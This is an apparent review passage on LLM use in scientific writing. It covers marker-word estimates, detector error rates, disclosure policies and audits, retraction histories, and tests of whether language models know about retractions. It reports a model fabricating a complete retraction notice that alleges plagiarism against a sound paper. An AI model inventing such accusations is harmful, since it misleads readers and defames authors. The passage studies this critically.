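Saad and Ting count marker words relative to length instead, and calibrate their model on 392 papers whose authors disclosed using an LLM. They estimate that 54% of astronomy papers in 2025 had LLM assistance, with a 95% interval from 46% to 62%. This estimate assumes that people's own use of the marker words kept rising as it had before 2020. If it stopped rising in 2020, the estimate is about 80%.

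In *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, the journal editor who blogs as telescoper (2026) objects that language was changing long before AI and would like to see 2006–2010 compared with 2011–2015 as a control. Saad and Ting allow for the earlier trend, but nobody can observe how astronomers would have written in 2025 without LLMs.

Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, ran roughly the control that telescoper wants by applying a word-set method to Korean abstracts from years before ChatGPT. The method found a false excess of at most 2.9 points in those years, compared with a lower bound of 33% for 2026. Ordinary language change therefore seems too slow to explain the result, at least in Korean.

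LLMs may also have changed how people write without them. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied unscripted podcasts, in which speakers can't paste in a chatbot's words, in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its expected level 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, then fell below it. In an experiment with 496 people, a chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". When participants later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%.

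If scientists pick up words this way, $p$ is higher than the old trend predicts and the estimates are too high. The effect is probably small for the rarer words. "Underscore" became less common than expected in the science and technology podcasts, while "underscores" became 29 times as common in MDPI's papers. It would be odd for scientists to use the word so much more in writing but avoid it in speech. For common words such as "these", the podcasts are weaker evidence that the effect is small, because a modest change in habits could explain much of a 17-point gap.

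Authors also avoid words that have become known as signs of LLM use. Thelwall and Kousha found that 30 of their 80 terms became less common in 2025, including "delve", which fell from 4.9% of articles to 2.1%. According to Saad and Ting, LLM-assisted astronomy papers used marker words at 3.5 times the normal rate in 2023 but only 1.5 times by 2026. If measured with a fixed list of words, LLM use would eventually appear to fall when authors had only become better at hiding it.

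### Polishing and ghostwriting

Saad and Ting drafted their paper themselves, then had Claude edit the prose throughout. The paper probably counts as assisted by their own definition, but so would a paper written entirely by Claude. Andrew Gray of University College London told 王 that current tools can't distinguish AI-edited papers from AI-written ones, which makes it hard for journals to screen out poor AI-generated work.

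The number of marker words might help a little in telling LLM drafting from LLM editing. Lee had LLMs write and edit Korean abstracts, then compared the results with real abstracts from 2026. The editing prompt added too few marker words to explain the number in the real abstracts, even if every author had used it. The drafting prompts could explain that number if LLMs had drafted 77–97% of the real abstracts. But real authors may ask for much heavier editing than Lee did, so this is weak evidence that most of them had an LLM write the first draft.

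Like a watermark, marker words are evidence only about a paper's wording, so they can't show where its ideas came from.

### Has science changed?

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (November 2026) that most trends in scientific writing had continued through the arrival of LLMs. They analysed 2.5 million papers in five disciplines from 2015 to 2025. Of 14,484 common words, 796 surged after 2022, 199 declined, and 71 rose and then dropped. But the density of scientific terms kept rising, as it had before ChatGPT, and computer-science papers kept moving towards the same standard sections.

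Biomedical papers appeared to become more alike in topic after 2022. Bekkerman and colleagues traced most of the apparent increase to standard passages about licences, data and authors' roles. After they filtered out 105 such phrases, the trend was much flatter.

The 1,066 affected words make up about 7% of the common words the study tested. The study calls them negligible by comparing them with the tens of millions of different words in the papers, which is unfair because most of those words are very rare. It also had only three years of data after 2022, so it could have missed small or recent changes.

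Their main conclusion is still compatible with Holzwarth's. If most authors use LLMs to improve their English, nearly every paper could show signs of LLM use while its topic and structure stayed the same. Neither study tested whether the papers' claims had become more or less accurate.

### Verdicts on single papers

*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026) points out that detectors have a poor reputation largely because people use them to judge individuals. Across a large collection, researchers can correct for a detector's errors with the formula for β. Here $q$ is the observed share of flagged papers, $p$ is the false-positive rate, and $r$ is the share of real cases that the detector catches. If Pangram caught 80% of the papers with AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the rest, a flagged share of 12.4% would mean a true share of about 15%. An editor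 can't use the correction to find out which papers were wrongly flagged.

The base-rate problem with watermark detectors applies here too. Suppose a journal receives 10,000 papers, 1% of them written entirely by LLMs, and a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 90 LLM-written papers and 99 others, so more than half of the flagged papers would be false positives.

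| | Papers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fully generated | 100 | 90 |
| Other | 9,900 | 99 |
| Total | 10,000 | 189 |

Only 90 of the 189 flagged papers, or 48%, are fully generated.

Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise the proportion of flagged papers that are fully generated to about 90%. But fully generated papers may be much rarer than 1%. Pangram's estimate was 6 in 5,077, or about 0.12%, and at that rate only about half the papers flagged by even the better detector would be fully generated.

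False-positive rates measured on old papers may also be too low for today's papers. Testing a detector on papers from 2021 measures how often it flags text written without an LLM. A journal looking for fully generated papers today has to distinguish them mostly from papers that LLMs have polished, and a detector could easily confuse the two. Suppose LLMs had polished 77% of the other 9,900 papers, and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag about 404 papers by mistake, and only 18% of all flagged papers would be fully generated.

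Marker words don't show what an author used an LLM for. If LLMs caused the whole rise in "underscores", then about 97% of the MDPI articles that contained the word in 2025 did so because of an LLM. The word would then be strong evidence that an author used an LLM, but she may have used it only to correct her grammar, as the journal allowed.

### Non-native writers of English

Authors who write in a second language face a higher risk of wrongful accusation. Lee avoids detectors partly for this reason, citing research showing that they are biased against non-native writers. Pangram's makers report false-positive rates of 0.01–0.1%, including on essays by non-native speakers. The 1,000 papers from 2021 support a low rate overall, but they are weaker evidence about any one group. If 100 of them came from Chinese authors and none were flagged, that would still be consistent with a false-positive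 rate of up to about 3% for those authors.

Even an error-free detector would have more effect on authors whose first language is not English, because they have more reason to use LLMs for translation and editing. The figures from She's study imply that if a journal questioned authors whenever a paper was flagged, it would question those in South Korea more than four times as often as those in the United States. All 20 American papers with more than one flagged passage had first authors with non-Anglophone names, though names are an imperfect guide to first language.

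The journal could ask these authors for drafts or for the text they wrote before translation, and many could probably provide them. But it might never contact a native speaker who had an LLM write her paper and then reworked the telltale passages.

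## Audits and experiments on disclosure of AI use

A journal can also ask authors whether they used AI, and most now do. Authors can disclose facts that no detector could recover, such as which tool drafted a paragraph and who checked it, but the journal usually cannot verify what they report.

### The rules since 2023

Soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, some papers listed it as an author. Publishers and their advisory bodies responded in 2023 with rules that an AI system can't be an author, that the human authors are responsible for the whole paper, and that they have to declare their use of AI. One journal's *Generative AI Policy* reproduces a position statement from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct. COPE argues that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work and, since it isn't a legal entity,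 can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. COPE wants authors to state which tool they used and how, in the methods section or a similar one.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has similar rules. *Use of AI by Authors* says that authors should describe their use of AI in the cover letter and, where appropriate, in the paper, and that failing to do so may count as misconduct. It is part of a section on AI that ICMJE (2026) added in January. Its advice to editors, *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, says that using AI to correct spelling and grammar is generally acceptable, and warns that authors may not admit to using AI even when asked.

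Publishers differ on what authors have to declare. JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, revised its policy in August 2026. According to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), authors may not use AI to generate references, opinion pieces or letters, and must declare other uses in the acknowledgements. But Editage, a company that sells editing services, reports that these authors can use standard writing tools to refine their text without declaring it. Balospe's *Journal-policy landscape on AI authorship*, an anonymous fact sheet, lists exemptions for grammar tools at Elsevier and for "AI-assisted copy editing" at Springer Nature.

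*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosure rules at 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences. Most of these rules closely followed a professional society's policy. The societies had made only minor changes to their policies since early 2023, and none specified what details a disclosure statement should contain.

Two proposals try to better define the threshold for disclosure. Resnik and Hosseini would require disclosure only of "intentional and substantial" use, such as generating evidence or analysis that affects the conclusions, as summarised in *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026). The other proposal is a draft global standard supported by COPE and the STM Association, *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026). Under its test, authors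 ask whether a peer would reasonably need to know about the AI use to understand how the research was done or to judge its reliability.

| Rule or proposal | Correcting grammar | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Declare; no exemption stated | Declare |
| ICLR 2026 (machine learning) | Declare | Declare any use of an LLM |
| NeurIPS 2026 (machine learning) | Exempt | Basic help with code exempt; describe an LLM that is an important, original or non-standard part of the method |
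| Resnik and Hosseini | Optional | Declare if intentional and substantial |
| Draft global standard | Generally exempt | Declare if AI substantively shaped or replaced human judgement |

ICMJE's wording probably covers the drug review's author, even though she only read an LLM's summary and wrote the sentence herself. The draft global standard has a category for summarising literature, but she would still have to decide whether a peer needs to know about this summary. She may think not, because she doesn't know that the summary left out the patients' age.

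### He and Bu's audit

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals from the top quarter of a standard citation ranking. In January 2025, about 70% of them had a policy on AI use: 3,556 required authors to disclose it, 27 banned it and two allowed it without mandatory disclosure. He and Bu found no policy for the other 1,529. By October, nearly 800 more journals had begun to require disclosure.

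He and Bu then estimated the proportion of AI content in the abstracts of 5,235,012 papers from January 2021 to June 2025, mainly from the frequency of adjectives. The proportion rose in parallel at journals with and without a policy, with no significant difference in monthly growth rates. Three other detection methods gave similar trends.

This is weaker evidence against the policies than the title suggests. Nearly all the policies allow authors to use AI if they declare it, so there was little reason to expect less AI use at journals that had one. He and Bu suggest that the true aim may be to regulate AI use rather than prevent it. They also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so a paper from mid-2023 could count as coming from a journal with a policy even if the journal adopted it a year later. Because papers take months to publish, even a policy that worked might not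 have affected the data yet.

He and Bu obtained the full text of 164,579 papers, including 75,172 published since 2023. They searched these for terms such as "ChatGPT" and used an LLM to check whether each passage declared AI help with writing, since many papers mention AI only because they study it. They found 76 papers with a declaration, about 0.1% of those published since 2023. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later.

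Two thirds of the 76 papers came from journals with a policy. About 70% of all the journals had a policy, so the share would be roughly the same if policies had no effect and journals with and without one published similar numbers of papers.

He and Bu estimate that, in the first quarter of 2025, one paper declared AI use for about every 40 whose wording suggested it. They calculated this ratio by dividing the estimated proportion of AI content, which it implies was about 17%, by the disclosure rate. They estimated that proportion for a whole group of abstracts and did not count individual papers. If 57% of papers had some AI assistance, as Siler estimated for 2025, the same disclosure rate would give a ratio of about 130 to one.

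Neither ratio measures how many authors broke a rule. He and Bu's method can't distinguish polishing from drafting, and some journals exempt polishing. If four in five of the 40 papers contained only exempt editing, there would still be eight papers that owed a declaration for each paper that made one. He and Bu also warn that their method may mistake formulaic technical prose or the English of non-native speakers for AI text, and that their full texts came disproportionately from open-access publishers. They report declarations in the methods and acknowledgements, so they may have missed some elsewhere. These limitations are unlikely to fully explain a disclosure rate below half a per cent.

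### What authors declare when asked

Authors declare AI use more often when a journal asks each of them at submission. BMJ Group began requiring this in April 2024. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues found in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* that 1,431 of 25,114 submissions to its journals declared AI use, and 87% of these mentioned improving the writing. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* that the rate of declared use at JAMA Network rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. In surveys that AlFayyad and colleagues cite, 50–76% of researchers said they used AI in their research, but they may not have used it for every paper.

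Machine-learning conferences get far more declarations. Mohapatra and Pruthi used an LLM to extract the statements from 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 3,216 accepted by EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. ICLR encouraged a separate section for these statements in 2026 and made it mandatory for 2027. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read the statements in 160 randomly chosen submissions and found none in which authors declared that they had used no AI.

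| Where | How authors declared | Share declaring AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Full texts in He and Bu, early 2025 | In the published paper | 0.43% |
| JAMA Network, 2023–2025 | Question at submission | 2.7% |
| BMJ Group, 2024 | Question at submission | 5.7% |
| EMNLP 2025, accepted papers | Paper or checklist | 40% |
| ICLR 2026, submissions | Separate section, encouraged | 64% |
| ICLR 2027, sample of 160 | Separate section, mandatory | All, though one reported AI only as part of its method |

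Machine-learning researchers probably use LLMs more than doctors do and are less embarrassed about it, so the form of the question can't explain the whole difference. The rise at ICLR is better evidence that a mandatory section works, because the conference stayed the same, although AI use presumably grew that year too.

More disclosure statements don't necessarily provide more information about how AI was used. Of the ICLR 2026 statements, 96.5% mentioned editing and only 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data. Some of this difference must reflect what authors do, but they also seem to be selective about which uses they disclose. In a Springer Nature survey, 28% of researchers reported using AI tools for editing and 8% for generating drafts. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) contrasts these figures with a small sample of published declarations,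 in which about 80% of authors reported proofreading or editing and only 3.5% reported generating text.

Mohapatra and Pruthi also found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions. Shared authorship did not explain the repetition. According to the statement, an LLM polished the prose but had no part in the ideas, methods or analysis. The detector Pangram flagged the statement itself as AI-generated.

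### Why authors stay silent

Researchers disagree about what they should declare. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary it is to disclose AI use in 21 tasks, from 1 (unnecessary) to 5 (always necessary). Generating synthetic data averaged 4.02, proposing hypotheses 3.54, translating a paper 3.31, writing or editing code 2.96 and finding relevant literature 2.46. Ratings rose by 0.49 points if the AI did most of the work with loose supervision, and fell by 0.44 if a person did most of it and checked the output closely. Individual ratings varied widely. The respondents were volunteers, who may care more about disclosure than most researchers do.

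How an author remembers her use of AI can also affect whether she thinks it needs disclosing. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) describes an author who develops an argument in long conversations with a chatbot and then rewrites every sentence. Looking back, she may treat the conversations as scaffolding she has since replaced. She may also compare herself with someone who accepts whatever the chatbot produces and conclude her own use was minor. Alex Glynn, whom Bradford interviewed for *The Scientist*, wants publishers to drop exemptions for "light editing" because nobody knows where it ends.

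Disclosure also takes work. JMIR Publications, a publisher of digital health journals, asks authors to submit all the AI conversations they used in preparing a manuscript, which could mean months of transcripts. Participants in the consultation on the global standard objected that disclosure is a burden, but nobody seems to have measured how many authors this burden deters.

Authors may also fear that readers will think less of them. In an experiment by Niszczota and Conway, which Mirończuk describes, 402 Americans judged a researcher who delegated part of a project to a language model or to a PhD student. They considered delegating to the model less morally acceptable, trusted the researcher less with future projects and expected less accurate results. The participants were not scientists, however, and did not know how the researcher had checked the output.

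People who know the field may react differently. Leysen and colleagues cite an experiment in which machine-learning experts compared three versions of a paper's abstract, one written by people, one written by an LLM and one edited by an LLM. Experts who knew how each version was produced rated all three higher than those who had to guess, and most often chose the edited version. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors who were editing AI-written abstracts found them slightly less readable if they knew that AI had written them. Reviewers later accepted 77% of the abstracts whose editors had known and 71% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

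Authors' fear of stigma is plausible, but Leysen and colleagues know of no experiment that varied only the AI-use statement and measured how human reviewers rated the paper.

### An experiment with AI reviewers

Leysen and colleagues measured how disclosing AI use affects the ratings given by AI reviewers, which some conferences have begun to use alongside human ones. They replaced only the text of the AI-use section in 150 ICLR 2027 submissions, creating up to nine versions of each paper. The versions declared no AI use, help with writing, code and research, an AI agent that ran the experiments under the authors' review, or an AI that did everything. Six AI models produced 23,652 reviews, with ratings from 0 to 10.

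Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research had no detectable effect on ratings. The average differed from the no-AI version by between −0.07 and +0.13 points, and no difference was significant. The agent statement significantly lowered ratings from three of the six models. The largest of these drops was 0.48 points, when Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave a rating without writing a review. All six models gave lower ratings to papers disclosed as entirely the work of an AI, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points.

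Even small penalties could matter near the cutoff. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers based on a single AI reviewer's rating, then switched one accepted paper at a time to the agent statement. Some accepted papers would be rejected on a second review anyway because the models are inconsistent. For the models with a significant penalty, the statement raised the rejection rate among accepted papers by 8 to 18 percentage points above that baseline.

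One of the models, Jev, returns a probability for each possible rating. When the conference used Jev's most likely rating, the statement raised the rejection rate by 13 percentage points. When it used Jev's average rating, which can take many more values, the increase was 77 points, because many accepted papers were only just above the cutoff.

The experiment used a single wording for each level of AI use. The statement that an AI agent did everything was blunter than most real disclosures. It was also the only admission of AI use that didn't say the authors took responsibility, so its penalty may partly reflect that omission. Even so, the results give authors a reason to describe an agent's work as "assistance". Such wording needn't be false, as most real authors already write that AI "assisted" them.

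### Testing the proposed repairs

Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a template in which authors state which important tasks AI did and didn't do, how they checked the output, and who takes responsibility. They would make disclosure mandatory for generating synthetic data, developing theory and proposing hypotheses, and optional for polishing text. Weaver and colleagues propose 18 standard categories and are considering requiring a statement even from authors who used no AI, as many journals already do for conflicts of interest. Authors would then have to lie to hide their use of AI.

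A template makes omissions easier to notice, but it can't ensure that the answers are true. The statement in 95 ICLR papers already contained all the details that Mohapatra and Pruthi's respondents expected. A template also works poorly for individual claims. The drug review's author could tick "literature summarization" and name the model, and a reader still wouldn't know which trials the model had summarised or that it had dropped the patients' age.

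One drawback of declaring AI translation is that it can reveal to reviewers that the authors aren't native speakers of English. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding such declarations until the review is over.

Since October 2026, JMIR Publications has turned authors' answers to a submission question about AI use into a separate statement in the published article. If journals also put these answers into each article's machine-readable metadata, auditors could count them without downloading and searching PDFs. The European Association of Science Editors (EASE), in its *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024), asks journals to monitor compliance and report on it regularly.

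Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia want the rules to be machine-readable. Before seeing any cases, a conference would have to list for each role the permitted and prohibited uses, the evidence it will collect, the rate of false accusations it will tolerate, and the penalties. Instead of "AI detected", a finding would then give, for example, a 38% probability of prohibited drafting, with a warning if the method is unreliable for short texts.

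Detectors can't reliably distinguish a review polished by AI from one drafted by AI, so the conference would also need evidence such as an edit history or a log from an approved tool. The proposal would work best if people wrote in a system the conference controlled, which is more realistic for a two-page review than for a paper that took a year.

Clearer rules won't be enough if people ignore them. The machine-learning conference ICML assigned its 2026 reviewers, partly at random, to either a total ban on LLMs or a policy that allowed limited help. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,486 of these reviewers anonymously. Of those under the ban, 22.5% admitted using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted at least one prohibited use. The policies had almost no effect on which papers the conference accepted.

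### Project Rachel and an identifier for AI authors

All these forms are designed for a person to fill in. Project Rachel tested what happens when the author is an AI system with its own scholarly identity. The project published more than a dozen papers, Google Scholar indexed them, other papers cited them, and a journal editor invited "Rachel" to review a manuscript. Two of its creators describe the project in *AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026). This single case shows that neither Google Scholar nor the editor had a routine way to notice that the author was an AI system, but it doesn't show how common such authors are.

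Human researchers can register for an ORCID iD, a permanent number that distinguishes them from others with the same name. Vidal and Monperrus propose an equivalent for AI systems, the AI Contributor Identifier (AICID), and have built an early prototype. It has five requirements:

- a link to the ORCID iD of at least one human operator, who has to authorise the registration
- a unique and lasting number for each AI author
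- a record of the model, its version, the operator and the date of creation
- a format that publishers and databases can include in their metadata
- a registry that anyone can search

If a paper by Rachel turned out to contain invented data, an editor could look up the number and find the person responsible. Databases could also separate AI authors from human ones without anyone reading the papers.

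But registration depends on the operator's honesty. Vidal and Monperrus, who wanted to expose the gap, would presumably have registered Rachel, but someone running a fake scholar to collect citations would not. They list journals' ability to automatically reject papers carrying an AICID as an advantage, but this would give operators a strong reason to leave it out. The link to a person is also only as reliable as ORCID, which may require only a confirmed email address. Vidal and Monperrus acknowledge that AI identities have registered with existing identifier systems.

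The operator also decides whether a new model needs a new number, so one AICID could cover several quite different systems. An AICID wouldn't apply to the drug review, because the review has a human author.

### Vouching for the content instead

Some researchers doubt that authors should have to account for their tools. Leysen and colleagues think a reviewer should judge the data and probably shouldn't mark down a paper because a master's student collected the data instead of the lead researcher. They would still let conferences require a disclosure statement but suggest not showing it to AI reviewers.

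According to Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026), the preprint server arXiv bans scientists for a year if their papers contain references invented by AI or other obviously AI-generated content. An author who used an LLM and checked every reference would not be banned for invented references, whether or not she disclosed using the LLM.

Mirończuk makes a philosophical argument that responsible authors need *authorial warrant*, the ability to understand, justify and defend each claim in their part of the paper. Declaring the use of a tool doesn't show that they have it. An author can have a model collect possible references and still keep her warrant if she assesses each source herself. If she lets the model choose which sources to use, she has delegated part of her judgement and needs to check the result in a way that suits the task.

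He doesn't conclude that authors should stop declaring AI use. If a model wrote the analysis code or generated data, he considers that part of the method, which readers need to know to assess the result. Judging content alone works best when readers can check all of it, as with a machine-checked proof, but readers of a clinical trial can't go back and observe the patients.

The drug review's author would fail Mirončuk's test if anyone applied it, because she couldn't say which patients the trial had studied. But she would sincerely vouch for her sentence, and a reviewer who saw only the finished text would have no particular reason to question it. A review article may cite 150 papers, far more than a reviewer will open. A reviewer who knew that an LLM had summarised 12 of them would know where to start checking.

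That only helps if the reviewer checks the 12 papers. The AI reviewers in the experiment lowered their ratings without checking any code or data. A journal could therefore give the declaration to whoever checks the references and data, and withhold it from those who score the paper.

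## Case histories of retracted papers and invented references

A reviewer who looks up the 12 papers that an LLM summarised may discover that a journal has since retracted one of them, or that one never existed. The reviewer can confirm a retraction by finding the public notice, but it takes longer to be sure that a paper doesn't exist, because there is nothing to find.

### How a retraction works

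A retraction is a public notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. The journal's editor decides whether to issue one, sometimes at the authors' request and sometimes against their wishes. A university can investigate its own researcher and conclude that she made up her data, but it can't retract her paper.

Many editors follow retraction guidelines from COPE, which revised them in 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, the grounds for retraction now include the use of paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts), authors whose identity nobody can verify, and undisclosed AI involvement. Read literally, the AI ground could cover a large share of recent papers, because few authors declare their use of AI.

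COPE wants editors to publish a retraction notice as soon as they are convinced that a paper is unreliable, without waiting for a slow university or for authors who don't reply. If the inquiry will take several months, the editor should publish an *expression of concern*, a provisional warning to readers. COPE sets no deadline. Andrew Grey of the University of Auckland, who has exposed many unreliable papers, told Retraction Watch that a notice should follow the decision within a few weeks but can take many months.

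The notice should also give the reason for the retraction. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, complains that some notices state only that the journal has retracted the paper. This may be partly for legal reasons. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a set of voluntary recommendations, points out that a journal may need a university's consent before it publishes a finding of misconduct. So a notice that doesn't mention misconduct is only weak evidence that the error was honest.

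Most of the NISO document is about getting word of a retraction to other systems, because databases, preprint servers and digital archives hold their own copies of a paper or its details. The publisher should put "RETRACTED:" in front of the title, with the colon to distinguish the label from a title that happens to begin with the word "retracted". It should also watermark the PDF, link the paper and the notice in both directions, make the notice free to read, and send the change in machine-readable form to the services that received the original. The recommendations don't cover ordinary corrections, such as one the journal would issue if the heart drug's investigators changed 20 heart attacks to 35.

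Crossref, which registers DOIs for most scholarly publishers, also holds records of retraction notices. Each record has an "update-to" field that contains the retracted paper's DOI, the type of update and the date. Publishers don't report every retraction, so in 2023 Crossref acquired the Retraction Watch database, whose staff collect retractions from PubMed and publishers' websites and check each one by hand. Crossref now puts these entries in the same field and labels each with its source, so anyone with a paper's DOI can check for a retraction in seconds. It also offers the whole database as a free file, which it updates every working day, according to its *Retraction Watch* page.

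### Wakefield's paper, 1998 to 2010

In February 1998 *The Lancet* published a study of 12 children by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues, who suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism. Other researchers soon objected to the tiny sample, and larger studies found no such link. But *The Lancet* did not retract the paper at the time, and MMR vaccination among two-year-olds in England fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04.

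In February 2004 the journalist Brian Deer reported in *The Sunday Times* that Wakefield had received money through a lawyer who was preparing a case against the vaccine's makers, and that some of the children were involved in the case. The next month ten of Wakefield's co-authors retracted the interpretation that the vaccine might cause autism, but left the description of the children in place. COPE now discourages partial retractions because readers can't easily tell which parts they may still use.

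*The Lancet* retracted the whole paper in February 2010, five days after a panel of Britain's General Medical Council ruled that Wakefield had acted dishonestly. The editors cited its false claims that the children were "consecutively referred" to the clinic and that an ethics committee had approved the investigations. These claims about procedure don't look suspicious to a reader, and outsiders could check them only against the hospital's and the committee's files. It took an investigative reporter and a long disciplinary hearing to get access to those files.

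Suelzer, Deal and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, read 1,153 works that cited Wakefield's paper. Of these, 73% cited it critically and 8% in support, and Wakefield was an author of 15 of the 94 supportive works. Among works from 2005 to 2010, 38% mentioned the partial retraction. Among those from 2011 to 2018, 72% mentioned either the partial or the full retraction, rising to 89% in 2018. Suelzer and colleagues counted a retraction as mentioned only if the work used some form of the word "retract", so a work that refuted the paper without using that word was counted as not mentioning the retraction.

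Software caused some of the omissions. PubMed showed a banner on the paper's page but didn't change the title, so when an author exported the reference to a program such as EndNote, the retraction appeared only in an obscure field. Web of Science, another database, added "Retracted Article" to the title itself, so the label remained in the exported reference. This helps explain NISO's insistence on changing the title. References saved before a retraction are a further problem, and Suelzer and colleagues credit the reference manager Zotero with checking for later retractions.

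### The Surgisphere papers, 2020

Surgisphere was a small American company that claimed to hold the health records of Covid-19 patients in hospitals around the world. Its owner, the surgeon Sapan Desai, co-wrote a preprint in April 2020 about ivermectin, a drug for parasitic infections. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* recounts that the preprint gave a death rate of 0.7% among patients who received the drug and 18.6% among those who didn't.

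Two journal papers based on the same database followed. On 1 May the *New England Journal of Medicine* published one about heart disease and blood-pressure drugs in Covid-19 patients. On 22 May *The Lancet* published the other, supposedly covering 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals, which linked hydroxychloroquine to a higher risk of death. Within days the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its international trial.

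Readers soon noticed that the *Lancet* paper reported 73 deaths in Australia by a date when the country had recorded only 67. Surgisphere replied that it had assigned an Asian hospital to the wrong continent, and the journal printed a correction. By then, more than 100 researchers had signed an open letter asking which hospitals had supplied the data, and both journals published expressions of concern at the start of June. The authors commissioned an independent audit, but Surgisphere refused to hand over the full data, citing its agreements with clients. Both journals retracted their papers on 4 June. Desai's three co-authors on the *Lancet* paper wrote that they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources".

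*The Lancet* took almost 12 years to retract Wakefield's paper but only 13 days to retract the Surgisphere paper. The pandemic explains part of the difference, since doctors everywhere were reading about hydroxychloroquine at the time. Surgisphere's figures were also easier to check, because anyone could compare them with public counts, whereas Wakefield's depended on confidential records. The standard of proof was different too. The Surgisphere paper was retracted because its co-authors couldn't trace the numbers to any hospital, and nobody had to show that the company had invented its patients.

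Still, the case is only partly reassuring. If the database had contained 60 Australian deaths instead of 73, nobody would have raised that particular objection. As with forged charters, nobody can count the frauds that went undetected.

The ivermectin preprint had not been published in a journal, and it disappeared from its server without a retraction notice. By then a Peruvian government report had cited it in support of the drug.

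### Citation after retraction

Most retracted papers are less famous than the Wakefield and Surgisphere papers, and authors who cite them hardly ever mention the retraction. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) started from 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed and found 13,252 sentences in open-access articles that cited one of them after its retraction. Only 722 of these sentences (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. The study excluded citations from the calendar year of the retraction, so most of the citing authors should have had time to learn of it before they submitted.

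Their review of earlier studies shows how much fame matters. In one of these studies, the journalist Charles Piller checked 200 articles that cited the Surgisphere papers.

| Retracted work | Citations checked | Share acknowledging the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| 265 papers in MEDLINE | 4,917 | 4.1% |
| Papers in PubMed (Hsiao and Schneider) | 13,252 | 5.4% |
| 46 psychology papers | 131 | 16% |
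| The two Surgisphere papers | 200 | 47.5% |
| Wakefield's paper, 2011–2018 (Suelzer and colleagues) | 502 | 71.7% |

Better databases seem to have done little to change the figure for ordinary papers since the 1990s, when two studies put it at about 3% and 7.5%. In 2025 Caitlin Bakker, who co-chaired the NISO group, gave about 5% in *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*.

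It is less clear how much retraction reduces citation. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* counted 6,327 citations after retraction and found that 30% of the cited papers had more citations after it than before. That comparison can mislead, because a paper retracted within a year has had little time to collect citations beforehand. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) gives a better picture, using a random sample of 400 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. Of the 397 it found in a citation database, other works had cited 53% a year or more after retraction. Most of the 397 had few or no such citations (the median was one and the mean 5.6), but a few continued to be cited for years, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210 citations.

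### Whether language models notice

A retracted paper and its retraction notice are separate documents, so a collection of training text may contain the paper without the notice. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* searched peS2o, a public collection of papers for training language models, for 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022 and found about a third of them. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

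In a 2025 study summarised in *Dead Science Walking* (2026), Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o-mini write 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that were retracted or otherwise in doubt. None of the reports mentioned the problem. The model might still have been able to identify some of the retractions if asked, so in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open-weight models directly. He gave the models, which ran without internet access, the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

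GPT-OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retracted papers, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. All three recognised 14 of the same papers, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance, so they had learned something, but their explanations were mostly wrong. The prompt may have lowered their performance slightly, because it told them to answer from the title and abstract, and they often replied that the text contained no sign of a retraction.

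Given the titles and abstracts of papers in good standing, the models wrongly called one retracted in only about one of every 1,700 answers. These errors could be very convincing. For one sound mathematics paper, a model made up a complete retraction notice that alleged plagiarism, listed the articles supposedly copied and ended with the editor-in-chief's signature.

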